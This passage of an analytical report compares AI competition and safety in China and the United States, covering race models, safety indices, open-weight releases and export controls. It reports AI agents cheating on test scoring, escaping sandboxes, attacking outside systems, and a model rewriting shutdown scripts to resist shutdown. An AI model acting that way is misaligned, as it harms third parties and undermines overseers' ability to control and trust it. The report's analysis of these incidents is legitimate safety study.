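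The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.3. The weaker team wins by 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 70%, compared with 40% if the stronger team had won.

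How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If there are *n* teams, one that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when:

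*s* = µ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. With µ at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Chance of disaster, full enmity (*e* = 1) | Chance of disaster, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 16 | 94% | 87.5% |

The first few rivals add most of the risk, though these figures illustrate a pattern and are not forecasts. At full enmity, going from two teams to five adds 30 percentage points, while going from eight to sixteen, roughly the difference between the United States and China, adds only about six. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams because the formula multiplies the two, so sixteen teams at half enmity run the same risk as eight at full enmity.

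Extra teams also increase the risk when every team knows every other team's capability. When each team knows only its own, more teams make things worse if precautions set a team back a lot (a low µ), but can make things better if capability mostly decides the race (a high µ). With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

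### What the race model assumes

The race model's result depends on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything and second place is worth no more than last. Today's AI companies sell competing products, and a latecomer such as Meituan can still find customers. A developer has less reason to take risks if coming second is still profitable. The model fits better if the first AI that can improve itself will leave its rivals far behind, as many people at the leading American companies believe.

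Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product more useful, such as work that stops an agent from deleting a company's files. However, their model may understate the risk of having many competitors, because they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer in tenth place could also release something dangerous.

The race model also leaves out regulators. In China, a developer cannot get ahead by skipping the tests that the CAC requires before a chatbot launches. Such rules remove the advantage of cutting corners however many competitors there are, but only for the precautions they cover. The CAC's tests mostly concern forbidden content, so companies can still compete by saving time on other precautions.

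In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a longer race in which developers choose how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any developer would ruin them all, but each considers only its own share of the losses. In Gan's main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

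The 18 months and the 75% are judgments Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the three developers would spend half their compute on research. The results therefore illustrate how competition could speed up development but do not measure how much it does.

In Gan's analysis, the effect of adding developers depends on whether each new company adds to the total danger. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many companies share it, each company is responsible for a smaller part and races harder. If every new company brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may respond by spending less on research. In the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still rises because there are more companies, even though each one is more careful.

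Secrecy also affects how hard developers race. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace they would choose together. Chinese developers publish more of their work than American ones, so sixteen of them might race less hard than sixteen secretive companies would. But developers usually publish late and leave things out, so the effect is probably much weaker in practice.

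Some experimental evidence also suggests that a developer's position matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make riskier choices, and that their opponents' behaviour also affected them. These findings came from exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test. The experiment varied only how much risk a player personally faced, so it does not show whether ten rivals would have a different effect from one.

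### Price wars and safety budgets

China's AI companies compete hard on price. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99%. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and Lin reports that the cuts severely damaged mid-sized companies. DeepSeek's permanent 75% cut in May 2026 looked likely to start another round of cuts, but reports of price rises followed in August.

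A price war could hurt safety by leaving less money for it. Suppose a developer charges $1 for an amount of text that costs 20 cents to generate. It has 80 cents left for everything else, including research and safety. After a 75% price cut, it charges 25 cents and has 5 cents left. It would have to sell 16 times as much to pay for the same safety team.

Several things weaken competition's effect on safety in China. Better chips and methods reduce the cost of generating text. ByteDance can fund safety work from its advertising profits, and DeepSeek from the billions of dollars it has raised from investors. A price war also drives some companies out of the market, which can reduce competition later.

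Competition for staff may affect safety as much as competition for customers. Lin notes that China's whole frontier AI industry lies within a two-hour flight, and that ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to hire rivals' researchers. Losing its best safety researcher hurts a start-up, but the researcher's knowledge moves to another developer. Poaching therefore harms the industry's safety mainly when the new employer assigns the researcher to work other than safety.

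Chinese developers have published few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by the launch date. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

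This is good evidence of secrecy but weaker evidence of carelessness. The companies could have tested their models privately, and the CAC requires them to submit tests that the public never sees. Some of the 857 models also date from years when few developers anywhere published safety results. The nine companies include some of China's richest, so thin margins probably don't fully explain the pattern.

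### How American and Chinese developers score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades American, Chinese and European developers together in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where F is 0, C is 2 and A+ is 4.3.

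| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− |
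| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, but the three leaders account for most of the difference. Meta and xAI average 0.99, not far above the Chinese average, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

Neither money nor the number of domestic rivals explains the ranking well. Z.ai, a start-up, scores about the same as Alibaba, and Meta gets a D+ despite having far more money than Anthropic. Mistral has little competition at home and comes last. The experts gave the Chinese companies low grades mainly because the companies had no published safety framework and relied on the government to tell them what to do. One expert called this "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks.

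The index probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are, because it depends heavily on what companies publish. Four of the five American companies answered the survey, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. Some indicators also ask whether a company has signed commitments that mainly involve Western governments. The institute tried to correct for this by briefing the experts on Chinese regulation.

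The column for current harms relies less on paperwork. It includes tests of how models respond to harmful requests, along with privacy, watermarking, military use and incident handling. Z.ai and Alibaba score only slightly below OpenAI and Google in this column, but far below them on risk assessment. Chinese developers may therefore be better at making a chatbot respond safely than at checking whether it could become dangerous. Chinese regulation is also strongest on chatbot responses and weakest on checking for danger.

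Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor gives each model a risk index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. The index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards. The first edition covered 15 developers in late 2025. According to *10 key insights*, a summary of that edition, the highest index any model had reached rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

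The GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The risk indices of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then fell, including for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic were building some of the most capable models at the time, so their safeguards must have offset much of the risk from those capabilities. This supports the case for a few large developers, or at least for those two.

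The later editions are less reassuring. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices can rise because models become more capable, even if developers take as much care as before.

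Chinese safety research has grown in the same period. Concordia, which released its *State of AI Safety in China* report for 2026 in July, has counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relayed the count, noted that much of the research comes from university groups. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much competing companies spend on safety.

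Chinese companies have also begun to do more about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. All this happened within a few months, while the industry remained as crowded as before.

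### The break-ins at American companies

The most serious known safety failures of 2026 happened at American developers. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed test environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. They tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came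 from an unreleased OpenAI model.

The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, because their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all their data came from a single week, although OpenAI has said agents had been using such message boards in training since May. None of this shows whether the company rushed because of its competitors.

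Anthropic had four incidents of its own, each involving a different Claude model. They happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. A configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

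At first, Anthropic treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After a closer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: their reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue, and they were reckless in pursuing their task. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents or tried to hide their actions. METR is investigating the incidents independently.

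Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company could not find a single cause in training. It said that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

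A hurried company might neglect routine work such as isolating a test environment, so the incidents are consistent with either a race or an ordinary mistake by a supplier. Accidents can also slow a race down. Last Week in AI reported that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that expects an accident to delay it by months has a selfish reason to prevent one.

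### Kimi K3 and the problem of comparison

The best-known Chinese case is milder. In August, the American company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. The sandbox had an open internet connection by mistake. Kimi found the test's answers on a public website and copied them, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Kimi did not break into anyone's systems, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did.

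Frontier Security thought Kimi's behaviour was still a serious problem, because anyone can download the model and it lacks strong safeguards. The American models were either unreleased or running with their safeguards deliberately lowered. But Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model it evaluated sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

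Kimi may have done less harm partly because it was worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi never did. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

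Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American companies (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). If it isn't yet, the Chinese industry's better safety record so far is mostly a matter of timing.

Differences in disclosure make the comparison harder still. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urges other developers to do the same. That search missed a fourth incident, so Anthropic later widened it to about 481 million records. A company that doesn't search will not find such incidents to report, even if they happened. The public learned about Kimi's case from an outside security company that could download the model, but an outside company could not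 have downloaded an internal ByteDance model.

These two differences could give equally unsafe companies very different reputations. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each try to break into an outside system 100 times during testing. If the American model succeeds half the time and the Chinese one 5% of the time, there are 50 American break-ins and 5 Chinese ones. If the American company then discloses 80% of its break-ins and the Chinese company 10%, the public learns of 40 American cases and probably one Chinese case at most.

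The incidents make the United States look worse than it is, but the Future of Life Institute's safety grades probably understate China's safety, because American companies gain from publishing more. Tests that outsiders run on both countries' models avoid much of this problem, but outsiders cannot test models that companies keep internal.

### Why three rivals may race as hard as thirty

A count of companies can also be a poor measure of competition. When the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the team in second place:

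*s* = lead ÷ *e*

With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and one ahead by 0.03 chooses 0.03. Adding teams matters only because it makes a narrow lead more likely. If µ is 1, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.25 with three teams and 0.03 with thirty. But if three companies are only 0.03 apart, the leader takes as few precautions as it would in a typical race among thirty.

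The leading American developers seem to be in that position. Amodei has described them as rarely more than a few months apart, and the rewards for winning are very large. A Chinese start-up in twelfth place may have many more competitors but little chance of finishing first, so it has less to gain from taking risks at the frontier. It may still neglect safety to save money, a different problem that a regulator could address with subsidies or shared testing.

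Competition has eroded at least some safety commitments in the American industry, even though it has only a handful of leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, and that some had made them depend on what competitors did.

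Secrecy makes it harder for those companies to trust one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival firms that can see each other's progress only after a delay, because each uses its newest AI internally before releasing it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models stronger than their public ones when their agents broke into outside systems.

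Reducing the number of developers would do less for safety than it first seems, particularly if those remaining were the closest rivals. A rule that binds all developers would do more to reduce the incentive to race. Gan finds that if only one developer slows down, the others also slow down, but by less.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by going faster.

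## Whether openly released models can still be regulated

Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models barred only foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Nobody could disable an open model for everyone, because the copies are on other people's computers. Most of the organisations that release very large open models are Chinese, but people in any country can download the models.

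### Why latecomers give their models away

A developer with the best model can charge a high price for access, so it would give up a lot of revenue by publishing the weights. A start-up with a weaker model could not charge much anyway, and releasing it for free may get the company noticed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that other Chinese start-ups saw from DeepSeek's success how an open release could help them attract investors and staff.

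A shortage of chips is another reason to release a model openly, because a start-up needs the same chips to train its next model and to serve its customers. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later, when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so that other companies could run the model.

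Suppose a start-up has 10,000 chips and needs 7,000 for training. If each of the other 3,000 can serve 400 customers, the start-up can serve 1.2 million people. If 5 million want the model, the start-up has to turn away 3.8 million. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve those people on their own chips. If they charge each customer $20 a month and pay the start-up a tenth of that, it earns $7.6 million a month from customers it could not have served. Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of outside hosts' revenue.

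Alibaba has more chips and a cloud business to promote, so it has less reason to give models away. It kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster thinks was probably a business decision. But it published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8, so a company's size alone does not determine whether it releases its models openly.

These incentives could also weaken. Asia Society describes the chip shortage as a problem Chinese developers now manage and no longer a crisis. A company that caught up with the leaders could also charge as much as they do. The supply of open Chinese models could therefore shrink without any order from Beijing.

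### What a regulator can no longer control

The developer of a hosted chatbot usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters on its servers to check inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, and can often remove the refusals with some further training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes that developers release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

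Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. One method, machine unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports criticism that such methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but says it is far too early to dismiss them.

The cost of hardware is still an obstacle to misuse, but many criminals could afford to run a capable model for a single user. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, but a single user needs much less. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, so three Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold them. Renting a server with eight of these chips would cost $32 an hour, assuming a price of $4 per chip per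 hour.

A law could make cloud companies check who rents their chips, as banks check who opens an account, but this would not stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. Rules on public services also still work, since a Chinese company that offers a chatbot must file it with the CAC even if the chatbot is built on someone else's open model. Open release therefore does little to protect ordinary businesses from regulation and mainly helps people who would have ignored the rules anyway.

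### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment of its V4 Pro 0813 model. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with an earlier version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

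V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help someone find and exploit security flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems. It was worse than its predecessor at manipulating people covertly.

In tests of whether the model would resist a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biology.

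Concordia AI cautions that in some standard tests, including those on shutdown, the model often detected that it was being tested. This might have made it behave better than usual, in which case 40% is too low. Or it might have treated the scenario as a game and done things it would not do in real use. Concordia AI also tested the model through an API, so its results do not show how the model would behave after someone retrained it to be harmful.

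### Kimi K3 and repeated attempts

American and British testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could warn people about the model but had no authority to delay its release. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

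Kimi was well behind the best American models on average, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The two most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

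One success in ten is a problem when the attacker can keep trying. Someone with access to 100 equally weak networks could expect to get through about ten of them. The company behind a closed model might notice the pattern and close the account, but Moonshot cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. A real attack would probably be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. Ten attempts are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

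Open models may not stay behind closed ones. A British analysis highlighted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) found that the gap in hacking ability between the two shrank in 2026.

### Two weeks' notice for GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting them.

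Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company reports on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. Z.ai had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and improved it only through later training, so a regulator that judged models by their initial training would have seen no difference between the two.

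The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in Linux and other widely used software. But the delay helps only if software makers fix the flaws and their customers install the fixes, which often takes much longer than two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and this requirement has no end date. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after the release.

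### DeepSeek's separate approvals

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December. The company now requires one approval to offer a model online and another to release the weights, so a model can pass the first and fail the second. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will assign each model to one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

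| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Written evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

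Before DeepSeek releases any model openly, it will test the model without the filters on its servers, as a downloader would run it. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management, security, legal, product and other teams and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

Because the tiers are relative, they can become more lenient. Suppose DeepSeek's next model is the best open model at hacking, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. This makes some sense, because an attacker could now use Moonshot's model instead. But if all the Chinese developers followed the same rule, the least careful of them would set the standard for the rest.

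V4 Pro 0813 would apparently fall into L1, since Concordia AI found that other open models performed better in every area it tested. The standard assessment would therefore have to detect the model's tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts.

Under its risk management policy, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis for the top tier. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with profit. No law requires DeepSeek to follow the policy, but with each new model the company will publish a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for the release. Outsiders could at least compare that statement with their own tests.

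### The draft export controls

By the summer, the Chinese government had also begun to consider limits. The Ministry of Commerce talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed requiring only a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers could not release the most sensitive models publicly, or could do so only within China.

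The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October is milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The table uses the ministries' explanation, as reported in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), with details from EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) and from a state-media account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

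| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | AI that generates malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted, so exporters need a licence | AI that finds security flaws; models trained on "important data"; agents above a set level of performance |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
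| Free | Access through websites, apps and APIs; small models that run on a user's device; technology that is already public |

The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold. The abilities threshold could cover an efficient model that stays below the other two, but officials would need a reliable way to rank models.

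Online access is exempt because foreign customers can use a service without receiving the technology behind it. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants closer oversight when a company transfers a model or installs it on servers abroad. The exemption also makes sense for safety, because DeepSeek can cut off a foreign customer who misuses its API, and Beijing can order DeepSeek to do so.

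By that reasoning, open releases should face the strictest rules because nobody can reverse them once they are made, yet the draft gives them an automatic licence. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the draft would do little to stop misuse of an open model unless officials placed the model in a banned or restricted category. It is unclear how they would classify a general model like GLM-5.3, which writes ordinary software and also finds security flaws.

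Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. On 22 October, the state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Both companies' models were already available abroad, so ordinary users noticed no change. The comment period closed on 15 November, but the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Registration remains required until they do.

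Registration could matter more than the draft's lenient terms suggest. It would give the ministries advance notice of some releases, including new versions that the CAC's registry does not capture. Officials could also start withholding the automatic licence, much as the CAC turned a post-launch filing into a pre-launch check. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but is not doing so now.

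### Webster's argument that Beijing is choosing to wait

Webster made a similar argument in August, before the draft appeared. The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials must not have considered those releases an unacceptable risk. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases, because open models win China goodwill, may bring customers to its cloud companies, and put pressure on American companies' high prices.

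Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. Someone who used an open model to organise against the Communist Party would still have to reach people through platforms the state monitors closely. A cyberattack or a biological threat would be more likely to change it. But China was already vulnerable to skilled hackers, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. For biological risks, officials might require developers to remove dangerous information from training data instead of banning open releases.

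Webster also thinks being behind gives Beijing time to react. People in Silicon Valley generally put the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. If very capable models cause a new kind of disaster, it will probably happen to the Americans first, and Beijing can then block the next Chinese releases.

That plan works only if the warning comes in time. Z.ai was surprised by how quickly GLM-5.3 learned to hack, and this happened only a month after Kimi K3 had looked far behind. A six-month lag also doesn't protect against a danger that a Chinese developer creates first. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, adds that officials may misjudge a model because they have no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities, and that the effects of a mistake about an open model would spread worldwide.

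Webster's inference also has a weakness. The CAC's tests mostly concern forbidden content, so officials may have allowed the releases without carefully assessing their dangers. Their inaction is good evidence that they had not decided to stop open models, but weaker evidence that they had weighed the risks and accepted them.

### The case for openness

Open models are easier for regulators to test than closed ones. An American official needs Anthropic's permission to test its strongest model, but anyone with enough chips can test Kimi K3. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments on the same version, and the developer cannot secretly change that version or hide an embarrassing result. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy and also claims that open models promote research and help defenders.

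In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to use AI to investigate the attack. The guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A lack of restrictions can therefore help victims as well as attackers, particularly when a filter cannot tell them apart.

Open weights also protect users from decisions by a company or its government. Z.ai made this point when promoting GLM-5.2 after Washington's June order against Anthropic. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), the pitch was that nobody can remotely revoke a model that runs on a customer's own machines. This helps a hospital that depends on AI, but it also means that a regulator that discovers a dangerous flaw can't remotely shut the model off.

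After GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills. The warning may be right, but OpenAI also sells closed models that compete with free ones. Open models could weaken such companies' influence over customers and regulators.

Public inspection is most useful for finding flaws that a later version can fix, but it comes too late for abilities that could cause a disaster. A regulator could get much of the benefit of public inspection by giving independent testers the weights before release, with enough time to retrain the model and see what it could do. Z.ai's two weeks with selected partners were a step in that direction, but the company chose the partners and the deadline.

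### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the most advanced models. They concluded that the United States had no competitive open alternative at that price.

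The investigation's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

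Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so officials cannot trace the models through payments. The committees group some of their recommendations under the title "Know What Is Running". They acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They worry more about differences in behaviour and security that ordinary tests might miss.

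The chairmen compare the models to Huawei telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is a serious inconvenience, but a company can replace software without removing physical equipment. Evidence from three companies also cannot show how much the whole economy depends on Chinese models.

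The report still shows how one country's AI industry can create regulatory problems for another. American developers kept their best models closed, while Chinese developers, short of chips and customers, gave theirs away. American businesses then used the Chinese models, whose developers most American rules don't reach. Congress can restrict which models Airbnb runs, and the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But Congress has much less influence over how Alibaba trains or tests Qwen.

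The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open models. American officials could require tests of those models before their release, which they cannot do with Qwen. But officials could not recall the American models either once companies had downloaded them.
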